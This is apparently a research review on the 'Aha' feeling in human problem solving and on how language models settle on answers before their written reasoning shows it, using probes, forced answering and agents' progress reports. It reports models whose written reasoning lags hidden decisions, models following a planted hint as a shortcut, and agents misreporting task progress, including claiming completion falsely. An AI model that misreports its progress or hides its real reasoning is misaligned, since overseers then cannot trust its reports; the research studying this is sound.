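| Remote associates | Ellis and colleagues | 63% | 38% |
| Shared category | Ellis and colleagues | 38% | 19% |
| Campus places | Ellis and colleagues | 63% | 34% |
| Rebus puzzles | Threadgold and colleagues | 65% | 54% |

Insight answers were right more often than analytic answers in every row. But insight answers to the category problems were still wrong more often than right, and they were no more accurate than analytic answers to the remote associates problems. An Aha therefore helps to rank a person's answers within one task, but the chance that an Aha answer is right varies between tasks.

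The ranking it gives is also fairly coarse. Suppose a student matched the averages for remote associates and labelled half of their answers as insights. Gamma would be 0.48, but AUROC would be only 0.63 because having only two labels produces many ties.

Most of this evidence comes from short puzzles. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, tested remote associates (three-word puzzles), classic insight problems and problems that people usually solve in steps, and asked people to rate the strength of each Aha from 0 to 100. They used a statistical model to predict whether an answer was right from the strength of the Aha, while controlling for pleasure, surprise and the feeling of having been stuck. The weight on the Aha was 0.51 for step-by-step problems, 1.02 for classic insight problems and 1.59 for remote associates. A stronger Aha therefore predicted a correct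 answer on all three types, but the weight was about three times as large for remote associates as for step-by-step problems. Results from three-word puzzles may overstate how useful the feeling is on longer work.

These findings seem to contradict Metcalfe's, since she found that growing warmth went with wrong answers. Webb and colleagues point out that Metcalfe collected her ratings before the solution, whereas Salvi's participants described the experience afterwards. In Metcalfe's data too, answers that came suddenly were more likely to be right. Sudden jumps in warmth preceded 52% of wrong answers in her 1986 study, according to *What about False Insights?*, and a larger share of right ones.

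### Guesses at the deadline

Salvi and colleagues attributed insight's advantage in accuracy to how people fail. Someone who is working through possibilities deliberately always has a candidate answer, and may give it when time is running out, even if it is wrong. Insight, on this account, is all or nothing. The work happens outside awareness, and a person who runs out of time before it is finished has no answer to give and leaves a blank. Researchers calculate accuracy from the answers people give, so these blanks don't count against insight.

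If this is right, insight's advantage is weaker evidence for the quality of the feeling than it seems. Analysis may produce correct answers as often as insight when people finish it, and look worse only because guesses are counted as analysis.

Threadgold and colleagues repeated their comparison using only answers given between two and ten seconds after the puzzle appeared, long before the 30-second limit. Insight answers were right 79% of the time and analytic answers 65%. That gap of 14 percentage points is slightly larger than the 11-point gap for all answers. It should have been smaller if last-second guesses were the main cause. The result doesn't rule out guessing in general, because people can also cut their analysis short and guess when they are bored or in a hurry.

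The difficulty of the puzzles may explain some of the advantage. Threadgold and colleagues recorded how much each correct solution had felt like insight to the person who found it, on a scale from 1 to 100. The nine easiest puzzles, which at least 88% of people solved, averaged 61, while the twelve that between 20% and 30% solved averaged 44. The puzzle with the answer "long overdue" averaged 64, and the one with the answer "foot in the door" averaged 26. Easy puzzles thus produce more right answers and also feel more like insight, so an Aha could be a fair sign of a right answer simply because it is a sign of an easy puzzle.

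Threadgold and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. At least on these puzzles, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of insight did. Confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for right answers and 43 for wrong ones, a difference of 32 points before rounding. On the scale from analysis to insight, right and wrong answers differed by only eight points. Confidence was about the same whether an answer had come by insight or analysis.

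### A shortcut for choosing ideas

Laukkonen and colleagues propose that people use the Aha feeling as a shortcut, the "Eureka heuristic", for deciding which ideas to trust. When people reach an answer by analysis, they can check the steps. An idea that arrives from unconscious work has no visible steps, and checking every such idea would take too long. In their account, the feeling reflects how well a new idea fits with what the person already knows. It draws attention to ideas that fit well and makes people willing to act on them.

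They support this with their own experiment, in which people squeezed a grip sensor to indicate an Aha while solving problems. People unintentionally gripped harder when the insight was more intense, and harder grips accompanied more accurate answers. This suggests that the strength of an Aha, and not only its occurrence, gives some information about whether the answer is right.

The proposal also predicts that an Aha should make an idea more convincing even when the Aha has nothing to do with the idea's merits. Laukkonen and colleagues tested this by asking people to unscramble one word in statements such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Solving the anagram is no evidence that the statement is true, but people rated statements as truer when they had solved it themselves than when the word was revealed to them. The effect was strongest when solving the anagram had brought an Aha.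 In later experiments with more than 4,000 people, irrelevant Ahas also increased belief in claims such as "free will is a powerful illusion".

People had evidently felt that something was right without keeping track of what it was. Topolinski and Strack found something similar with coherence, where pleasant ease from an irrelevant source made unrelated words seem to belong together. Topolinski and Rolf Reber offer a similar account of the Aha experience, in which thinking suddenly becomes easier and this links the pleasure, the surprise and the sense of truth.

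### Wrong answers that feel right

Some false insights are compatible with Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal, because a shortcut only has to work most of the time. How common and convincing false insights are matters more than whether they occur.

In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley asked 70 students to explain magic tricks and to rate the Aha for each solution from 0 to 100. The average rating was 66.5 for right answers and 52.3 for wrong ones, although nobody had told the students which answers were right. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong answers, or 37%, got ratings above the average for right ones.

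The tricks were hard, and only 654 answers were right. If about half of those scored above their own average, roughly 330 right answers came with a strong Aha, compared with 417 wrong ones. Students with a strong Aha would then have been wrong more often than right, even though the feeling distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The same can happen with any imperfect signal when most answers are wrong.

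The share of false insights may be somewhat inflated, because the raters counted a solution as wrong if it lacked a key element, even if the student had suddenly seen how part of the trick worked.

On ordinary word puzzles, Aha moments feel weaker when the answer is wrong than when it is right. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* reports an experiment in which 64 students who had an Aha rated its strength from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.09 for right answers and 2.20 for wrong ones.

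Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, set out to produce false insights. They had 150 students study lists of ten related words, such as flowerpot, shovel and seedling. After each list, the students solved four anagrams: one of a word on the list, one of a related word that was not on it, one of an unrelated word, and a lure. For the list above, the researchers made the lure by arranging the letters of "endanger" to look as much as possible like "gardener".

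Each student saw one of two versions with different words. Students had false insights on 35% of the lures in one version and 39% in the other, compared with 6% to 9% of the other anagrams. This was partly because the lures produced more wrong answers of every kind. But the lures also made an Aha more likely when students did not find the right answer. On those trials, they had an Aha on 41% to 48% of the lures and 14% to 27% of the other anagrams.

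In the version with 39% false insights, students solved only 4% of the lures. Even if all of those solutions came with an Aha, about nine in ten Ahas on the lures were false. The students could not tell which anagrams were lures, so they could not have learned to discount the feeling only on those.

The strength of the feeling also did little to distinguish true insights from false ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students rated their false insights at 5.81 on average and their true ones at 6.12. That gap is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 22% in the experiment with ordinary word puzzles. The comparison is rough because the puzzles and scales differed, but it suggests that a good lure removes most of the difference in feeling that people could otherwise use to judge their insights.

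A second experiment, with 150 people online, varied the two factors separately. Some people studied related words and others studied random ones. Some saw lures whose letters resembled the tempting word, and others saw lures with the letters in random order. The percentages are the share of lures that produced a false insight.

| | Letters resemble the tempting word | Letters in random order |
|---|---|---|
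| Related words studied | 24% | 12% |
| Random words studied | 7% | 9% |

Grimmer and colleagues had expected the word list to matter more than the appearance of the letters, but only the combination clearly raised the rate. The difference between 12% and 9% could easily be chance. Even the combination worked less well than in the laboratory. The students there had heard the lists as well as read them, while the online participants only read them silently, so the words may have been less active in the online participants' memory.

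### Why a valid cue can fail

"Endanger" has two Ns and one R, and "gardener" has one N and two Rs. Anybody who counted the letters would have caught the mistake in a few seconds, so the feeling evidently came from something else. "Gardener" was already active in memory because of the list, and the letters looked right, so it came easily and seemed to fit.

When a word comes to mind easily for an ordinary anagram, the ease is good evidence that the word is correct, because letters that strongly suggest a word usually spell it. In the same way, if "horse" comes to mind for power, shoe and radish, all three words probably led to it, and a wrong word would rarely be associated with all three. People don't have to know why the feeling works for it to be useful, because in most puzzles the solution itself causes the ease.

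The list used by Grimmer and colleagues would have brought "gardener" to mind whatever the anagram was, so how easily the word came was no longer evidence about the letters. They conclude that the reliability of an Aha depends on the knowledge behind it. Someone with mistaken beliefs about a subject could have the same trouble outside an experiment, because a new idea that fits those beliefs would feel right whether or not it was true.

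Ellis and colleagues' results fit this emphasis on knowledge. The researchers also tested their students' memory, attention, reasoning and general knowledge. Only general knowledge, which included vocabulary, independently predicted how many problems students solved by insight. The same was true of problems solved by analysis, however, so the role of knowledge isn't specific to insight.

How to act on an Aha depends on how long the idea takes to check. When a check takes seconds, as it does with an anagram, an Aha should prompt a check rather than replace one. The feeling is most valuable when checking is slow and someone has to choose which of several ideas to pursue first.

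### Ideas without a right answer

People also have Ahas when there is no single solution. The 64 students in *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* listed members of categories such as fruits or things that make noise, and called 30% of their responses Ahas. On average, these Ahas were as strong as the ones they had on word puzzles. Aha responses tended to follow longer pauses and were given by fewer other students. So the feeling can't be purely a signal of correctness, since naming a fruit doesn't solve a problem.

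In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries kept by 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Each day for two weeks, the participants recorded their most creative idea, noted whether it had come with an Aha, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. They rated the ideas again six months later.

| | At the time | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
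| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers initially rated their Aha ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, but later only 0.26 higher. For the physicists, the gap shrank only from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists usually work on problems with a definite answer, which their existing knowledge can help them recognise, while writers have no such answer to compare their ideas with. They call the initial overrating the "Aha! glow". In their second study, a laboratory experiment, stronger Ahas were associated with better performance both on problems with one answer and on open-ended ones. On the open-ended task, however, people's ratings of their own creativity rose with the strength of the Aha far more than objective measures of creativity did.

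The diaries are weaker evidence than the laboratory puzzles because nobody else judged the ideas. The physicists may have kept thinking well of an Aha idea because it had worked or because they were attached to it. The physicists and writers also differed in age and sex, and a physicist's most creative idea of the day wasn't necessarily the answer to a problem. Still, attachment alone doesn't explain why the writers, who had just as much reason to be fond of their ideas, came to think less of those that came with an Aha.

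## The view that models register inside themselves that an answer is forming

To find out how close someone is to an answer, a psychologist has to ask them or look for indirect signs such as eye movements. A researcher studying a language model can stop it in the middle of a problem, see what answer it would give at that point, and then let the original run continue unaffected. The researcher can also read the network's internal activations. Several teams that have used these methods conclude that a model often forms an answer before writing it down. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues for a strong version of this view, in which the activations have often largely determined the answer before the written reasoning shows it.

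### Following an answer through a trace

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 23 and writes: "17 times 20 is 340. 17 times 3 is 51. Together that makes 391. Let me check that." In forced answering, a researcher cuts the trace after the first sentence, adds a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the probability the model assigns to 391 coming next. The researcher then repeats this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The probability might be 5% after the first sentence, 40% after the second and 99% from the third onwards. If the model had ended with 381, the researcher would have tracked 381 instead.

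Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recording only the probability of the answer's first token is often convenient, but it can mislead because different answers, such as 49 and 420, may both start with the token "4". Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded traces with such clashes, about 9% of the total, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*.

Forced answering is slow, since a trace of 200 sentences needs 200 extra runs. A probe takes much less compute because it learns to predict the model's final answer from activations the model has already produced. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that a simple probe reading one token at a time did little better than chance. An "attention probe", which uses all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most heavily, worked better.

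### Easy questions and hard ones

In a study published in March 2026, Boppana and colleagues compared a probe, forced answering and a text monitor. The monitor was a second language model that read the unfinished trace and identified which answer, if any, the first model had settled on. It could use only the written text, so if the other two methods identified an answer sooner, that suggested the first model was closer to an answer than its writing showed.

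The experiments used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering usually identified the model's final choice from the start of the trace, while the monitor did so only later. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

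The researchers compared how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rose through the trace. A difference of zero means that they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it fell by only about half on the science questions.

One recall question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning, but the word suggests a show for an audience, which goes beyond the evidence. Developers train these models to reach right answers and do little to discourage extra text, so a model might keep writing just because it wasn't trained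 to stop.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained to forecast events. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning mainly raised the probability of the candidate that was already most probable, and it improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in its training.

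### Second thoughts

If the answer is often settled so early, a model that writes "wait, let me reconsider" might not be reconsidering anything. Boppana and colleagues tested this on 522 of DeepSeek-R1's recall traces. In 215 of them, the probe's probability for the final answer was at least 90% throughout. Second thoughts or sudden realisations appeared 2.0 times per hundred steps in these traces and 4.5 times in the others. Outright backtracking appeared 0.1 times per hundred steps, against 0.3 in the others.

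Second thoughts are therefore more common when the answer is less settled. But their rate only roughly doubles, which does not support the claim in the abstract of *Reasoning Theater* that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe. Difficulty could also explain some of the link, since a hard question might both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more checking.

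The researchers then checked whether second thoughts came within ten steps of a shift, which they defined as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer between two steps. With DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, second thoughts were twice as common after a shift as at other times. The pattern disappeared on the science questions, and with GPT-OSS the second thoughts tended to come before the shifts. The results also varied considerably with the window and the threshold, so nobody can yet use a "wait" in the text to tell when a shift occurred.

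Some cases do look like real changes of mind. On a question about what a line of Python 3 code prints, the probe rose to 90% for the option that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another option.

### An answer, or just the next word

A probe might be detecting what a model is about to write rather than a decision. Just before a model writes "391", its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce "391", whether 391 is its conclusion or a candidate it is about to reject. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities by giving models artificial puzzles with several named candidates. Using only traces that ended correctly, they took the activations from just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. They trained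 one probe to predict the name about to appear and another, on the same activations, to predict the final answer.

With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the first probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. The second was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The researchers also measured how well a probe could read the final answer near the point in the conclusion where the model wrote it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before that point, then reached 39% accuracy four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after, its accuracy had fallen back to 39%.

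So on these puzzles the probes picked up the next name and almost nothing about the outcome. If a probe can read an answer from a model, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has decided on it, unless the researcher has also checked what the model was about to write. However, Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own result. When they tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on ordinary MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so the researchers can't say which of these explains the different results.

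The counterexample uses the same kind of question on which Boppana and colleagues found early answers. Their "New World Order" trace also counts against the objection. The model named all four options three times, so a probe that read only the next name should have swung between A, B, C and D, but the probe stayed on B. Forced answering avoids the problem by making the model write an answer at every point, but the prompt may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept working.

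### A jump in a single sentence

Scalena and colleagues, writing in June 2026, used forced answering to find out how quickly an answer settles. They cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how much each new sentence raised the probability of the final answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary".

Every trace has a largest rise, so a boundary is informative only if that rise is much larger than the others. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the GPT-OSS family, on competition maths problems from the MATH-500 set, the median trace had a largest rise 4.6 times as big as its second largest. Dividing a fixed total rise at random among 20 sentences would usually make the largest share less than one and a half times the second largest. Most of the probability values also lay close either to the level before any reasoning or to the level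 at the end, with few in between.

The position of the jump in the trace depended mostly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues had found that question difficulty mattered most, but they used two quite different sets of questions, while three of the four sets Scalena and colleagues used involved hard maths or logic.

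Before the jump, some traces contained confident answers that the model later dropped, which the researchers call mid-guesses. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Different attempts at the same problem also tended to produce the same mid-guesses. This suggests that the problems naturally lead to certain wrong answers, much as people looking for "horse" are drawn to "power outage". Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common at the start of sentences after the jump as before it.

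The researchers tested whether the model's answer depended on the text before the jump by corrupting that text. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a set of harder maths problems, they changed a share of the numbers by between one and five, then checked whether the model still gave its original answer when forced to answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, text before the jump corrupted | Original answer kept, text after the jump corrupted |
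|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Damage before the jump was clearly worse than damage after it, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers corrupted the later text, the model could still read the intact working before it. When they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed everything after the jump, which left the model with no clean text to use. A fairer test would keep the later text in both cases.

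Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The last figure in the table is hard to reconcile with that, because corrupting half of the numbers in that text changed the answer 28% of the time. A safer claim is that the later text rarely changes the answer when nobody has tampered with it. Even this is partly true by definition. If a model settles on a wrong answer, checks its work and corrects itself, the largest rise towards its final answer will probably come at the correction, so the check that led to the correction will count as text before the jump.

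### Whether the jump is sudden insight

Forced answering measures something different from Metcalfe's warmth ratings, although the jump looks like the machine version of her flat warmth followed by a sudden solution. Metcalfe asked people how close they felt, while forced answering records what the solver says when it has to answer immediately. If she had instead demanded an answer every 15 seconds, her students' answers would probably have changed suddenly on the algebra problems too, even though their warmth rose gradually.

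In the multiplication example, a model that has written 340 and 51 has done most of the calculation, but it may still put little probability on 391 because it has not yet added the two numbers. Forced answering doesn't count partial results that don't yet point to the answer, so the probability can jump suddenly even when the calculation progresses steadily.

Metcalfe's evidence for insight also depended on a contrast between insight problems and routine ones. Scalena and colleagues found their largest jumps on competition maths, which resembles the algebra in her study more than the prisoner's rope problem. Nobody can tell whether these jumps have anything to do with insight until someone tests whether they are sharper on insight problems than on routine ones.

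Scalena and colleagues' study also can't show whether an answer forms differently when it is wrong, because their selection of traces removed nearly all the errors. They dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. That makes sense for studying how reasoning leads to right answers, but the difference between right and wrong answers was the most useful part of Metcalfe's results. If warmth rises gradually before a mistake and suddenly before a correct answer, a solver could treat a gradual rise as a warning.

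In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) used forced answering on a model that works with both images and text, as it solved visual maths problems. They plotted the model's confidence in its eventual answer separately for right and wrong answers. The two curves almost coincide, so confidence grew at about the same rate whether or not the answer was right. In one example, the probability rose sharply as the trace converged on a length of 3 inches, when the correct length was 2. The researchers argue that by the end of a trace, the probability mostly reflects how well the answer agrees with the reasoning the model has just written.

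A model can settle on a wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and colleagues copied activations from one run of a model into another and sometimes recovered the correct answer from a trace that had ended in a wrong one. Using such information to reliably tell right answers from wrong ones is a different problem from detecting that an answer has formed.

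An answer can also form early for a bad reason. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models hard maths problems with a hint that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. They counted a trace as a shortcut if the model got the problem right with the hint and wrong without it. Confidence in these traces tended to be high from the beginning. Ranking traces by how early confidence rose separated shortcuts from genuine solutions with an AUROC of 0.78 on maths, but only 0.64 on questions about code. Early confidence doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because the models in *Reasoning Theater* also formed answers early when they simply knew them.

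### Why average curves look gradual

Zhang and colleagues report that confidence rose more gradually in honest reasoning. This may still be consistent with the single-sentence jump, because their curves average many traces. The average rise in Bowers's clue task has the same problem. In the invented example below, four traces each go from 0% to 100% in one step, but at different points, so their average rises gradually.

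| | Start | After a quarter | Halfway | After three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

An average over many traces can rise smoothly even when no single trace changes gradually, as with the science questions in *Reasoning Theater*. For any one question, the forced answer at a given point either matches the final answer or doesn't, so the curve for that question can only move in steps. The smooth rise appears only when the researchers average over questions. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) similarly notes that coarse summaries of a trace's activations can hide changes from step to step.

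The curves from Welch and colleagues have the same weakness. Because they are averages, they could coincide even if right answers formed suddenly and wrong ones gradually. Average curves can show when answers tend to form, but researchers have to measure each trace separately to find out how abruptly they form, as Scalena and colleagues did with their ratio of largest to second-largest rise. Computing that ratio for wrong answers would be the closest test yet of Metcalfe's finding in a machine.

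### Stopping early

If the answer has already settled, the rest of the trace wastes time and electricity, so researchers use probes to cut it short. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached a chosen level of confidence and took the probe's answer as final. This kept 97% of the model's normal accuracy on both the recall and the science questions. It saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions, with a threshold of 95%, and 50% on the science questions, with a threshold of 80%.

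Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when a model had reached its final answer. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal on MATH-500 kept 89% of its normal accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probe did better than cutting every trace at the same fixed fraction. It did worse on logic puzzles unlike its training problems, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of the tokens.

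*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses forced answers for training instead. At certain points in a trace, the researchers force an answer of up to 16 tokens and calculate its average token probability. They round this up to the next 2% and train the model to state the result as its confidence so far. They don't use an answer key to set these targets. The model therefore learns to report how settled its answer is, which a user could easily mistake for how likely the answer is to be right.

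### How much work is left

A user waiting for a long piece of reasoning might prefer a progress bar to a probability. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, define progress at a point where the model has written k tokens as

progress = k / (k + expected remaining length)

If a model has written 600 tokens and would on average write 400 more, its progress is 60%. If it then finds a mistake and would on average write another 1,800, its progress falls to 25%. The expected length is impractical to calculate exactly, so the researchers estimate it from the trace's actual length.

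They first checked whether activations contain this information. They divided each maths trace into ten equal parts and trained probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe, on the model Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its average error was about 1.1 parts, compared with 2.5 for always choosing one of the middle parts. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, longer than any it had trained on, its accuracy fell to 21.2% and its average error rose to 2.0 parts.

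They then trained three models to write a percentage after each segment of their reasoning. Percentages inserted at regular intervals are easy to extrapolate, so in some versions the researchers hid up to half of the earlier ones during training. The best version, again of Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of 16.1 percentage points on maths problems. Always reporting 50% would give an average error of 25 points if the reports were spread evenly through the trace. The best versions of the two smaller models were off by 28 and 29 points, so they were probably less accurate than always reporting 50%.

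A bar can also do well just by counting tokens. If traces for a certain kind of problem average 4,000 tokens, the bar can show 25% after 1,000 without using any information about how the problem is going. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared their bars with such rules. Overall, the best bars beat the rules on maths, but the rules often beat the bars on a set of logic and spatial puzzles. On very long maths traces, Qwen3-4B's bar was off by 19 points and the rules by 37 or more. However, the researchers picked those traces for being unusually long, so a rule that assumes average length was bound to fail on them.

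Some error is unavoidable, because a model might finish quickly or slowly from the same place in a trace. To measure this variation, the researchers continued Qwen3-4B's traces eight times from each of 3,000 places. The resulting progress values differed from their average by only 2.7 points, so random variation in length explains little of the 16-point error.

Even a perfect bar of this kind would not measure warmth. It would reach 100% at the end of every trace, including those that end in a wrong answer. If gemma-4-26B settles on its answer a fifth of the way through, the bar should read 20% when the problem is effectively solved. The training labels come from finished traces, so they only go up, even when the model has just discovered a fatal error in its working.

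In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied small models that reason for a set number of steps in their activations, without writing words. At each step, they estimated how often the model would answer correctly if it stopped there. They define remaining progress as the best success rate over the whole run minus the best so far. If the best rate so far is 60% and the best over the whole run is 80%, then 20 points remain, however many steps it takes to gain them.

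Under this definition, further work can sometimes have no value, and later steps sometimes overturned a right answer that the model had already reached. Chen and colleagues trained an estimator to predict remaining progress from the activations so far, and used it to decide how many more steps to run. This raised a model's accuracy from 71.7% to 78.9% on one set of arithmetic problems, and cut computation by up to 29% across their experiments. However, the estimator needs the correct answers during training, and the gains come from very small models on school arithmetic.

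### Steps left in a formal proof

In a formal proof, closeness to a solution has a definite meaning. In Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, the user applies commands called tactics to a list of goals, and the proof is complete when no goals are left. The distance to a solution from any point in the proof is the smallest number of tactics that would finish it. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so a finished proof can't be a lucky guess.

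In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict this distance. They used an existing prover to search for proofs, kept the shortest one it found for each theorem, and labelled every point along it with the number of steps remaining. The model predicted the number exactly 75.8% of the time, with a mean error of 3.15 steps, which implies that its wrong predictions were off by about 13 steps on average. Errors that large are a problem for someone using the predictions to decide whether to carry on. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when the model wasn't given the list of tactics used so far. That list shows the strategy of the proof but also how long the proof already is, so some of the benefit may again come from counting.

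The researchers then used the predictions to guide a search. Normally the prover continues from the point whose tactics it rates as most probable. They combined that rating with the predicted number of steps left, and tried different weights for the prediction.

| Weight on predicted steps left | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

A little guidance helped, but relying on it completely was far worse than ignoring it. The training data probably explains much of this, because every example came from a successful proof and none was a dead end, where the true distance is infinite. Most points in a search may be dead ends, but the model still gives each one a finite distance. A person who had practised only on solvable problems might make the same mistake.

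*VERITAS* (2026), another system for finding Lean proofs, prompts a language model to estimate the probability that each partial proof can be finished in a few more steps. It accounts for dead ends by instructing the model to give zero if the remaining goal is false.

Counting steps has its own difficulty, because one tactic can do far more computation than another. *Reap* (2026) describes a prover whose training rewarded short proofs, measured by the number of actions. During training, the prover increasingly used Lean constructs that pack several operations into one action. These can make a search more efficient, but they can also make a proof look shorter without reducing the computation it needs, and the most complicated ones slowed the search.

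## The view that models' reports of progress cannot be relied on

Most people who use a model can't read its activations or train a progress bar for it, so they must rely on what it writes. This matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and responding to the results. An agent can work for hours unwatched, and what it writes often determines when it stops. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 popular software frameworks for running agents and found that 13 normally rely on a signal from the model to end the task.

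An agent working on a task can report its progress or forecast whether it will succeed. Researchers have found serious faults in both the reports and the forecasts, but the faults differ, and some are easier to correct than others.

### Checking progress reports against the facts

Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, an existing test in which an agent helps a simulated customer, here with phone faults. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, to say whether it was still gathering information, was about to act but had changed nothing yet, had changed something but not finished, or had finished.

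Before reading the agent's tag, a program found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated phone system and checking the system's state. That state can't show whether an agent has gathered enough information, so the researchers accepted either of the first two tags until that state changed. This makes the early reports easier to get right.

Eleven models attempted the full set of phone tasks. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.8-Max left out the tag about 90% of the time or more. The other seven nearly always included it, and the table shows how often it was correct.

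| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | about 16% | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | about 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (wrapper removed) | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra (wrapper removed) | 100% | 100% | 48% |

Partway through a task, GPT-4.1 chose the right tag 5.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 11.5%, which is worse than choosing one of the four tags at random. In the models that did worst at this point, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage of the task. In the remaining errors, the models reported that the agent had finished when it hadn't.

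These models were therefore mostly understating their progress. The errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults to fix, which suggests that some may have been simple misreadings of a tag's definition. An agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix the next is "about to act" in ordinary English, so it might choose that tag and overlook the condition that nothing has changed yet.

The newest models' reports were instead less accurate after the models finished a task than partway through. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, so the program that read the tags rejected all of them. Once the researchers removed the wrapper, the model was right every time partway through and 48.1% of the time after finishing. Claude Opus 5, which ran on slightly fewer tasks, was right 95% of the time partway through and 64% after finishing.

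Much of GPT-6 Astra's trouble at the end seems to come from caution. It sent 135 messages after the task was complete. In 18 of them it had just handed the customer to a human colleague, and in 42 the customer had not yet said anything to suggest that the problem was solved. GPT-6 Astra did not report completion in any of these 60, but it did in 65 of the other 75. It is reasonable to wait to hear that the phone works before calling the job finished, so the 48% partly reflects a disagreement about what "finished" means.

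### Not knowing and not reporting

A model that omits a report or gives a wrong one may still be keeping track of its task and have only failed to follow the reporting instructions. Wang and colleagues examined this with 12 scripted tasks, which let them choose when a report was due. In one, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The script stops once the meeting has been moved. At that point, the model should say what comes next and add the tag for unfinished work.

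The main comparison covered seven models: GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, and three Qwen models from the 3.5 and 3.6 series. They gave a correct report 0% to 35% of the time when one step was done and another remained, and 54% to 98% of the time when the task was finished.

Few of the failures were wrong statements about progress. At the two points where the model could have taken an action, 48% of its responses took one instead of reporting progress, 25% were replies without a tag, and 11% had a badly formed tag. Another 11% were correct, and about 4% named the wrong stage.

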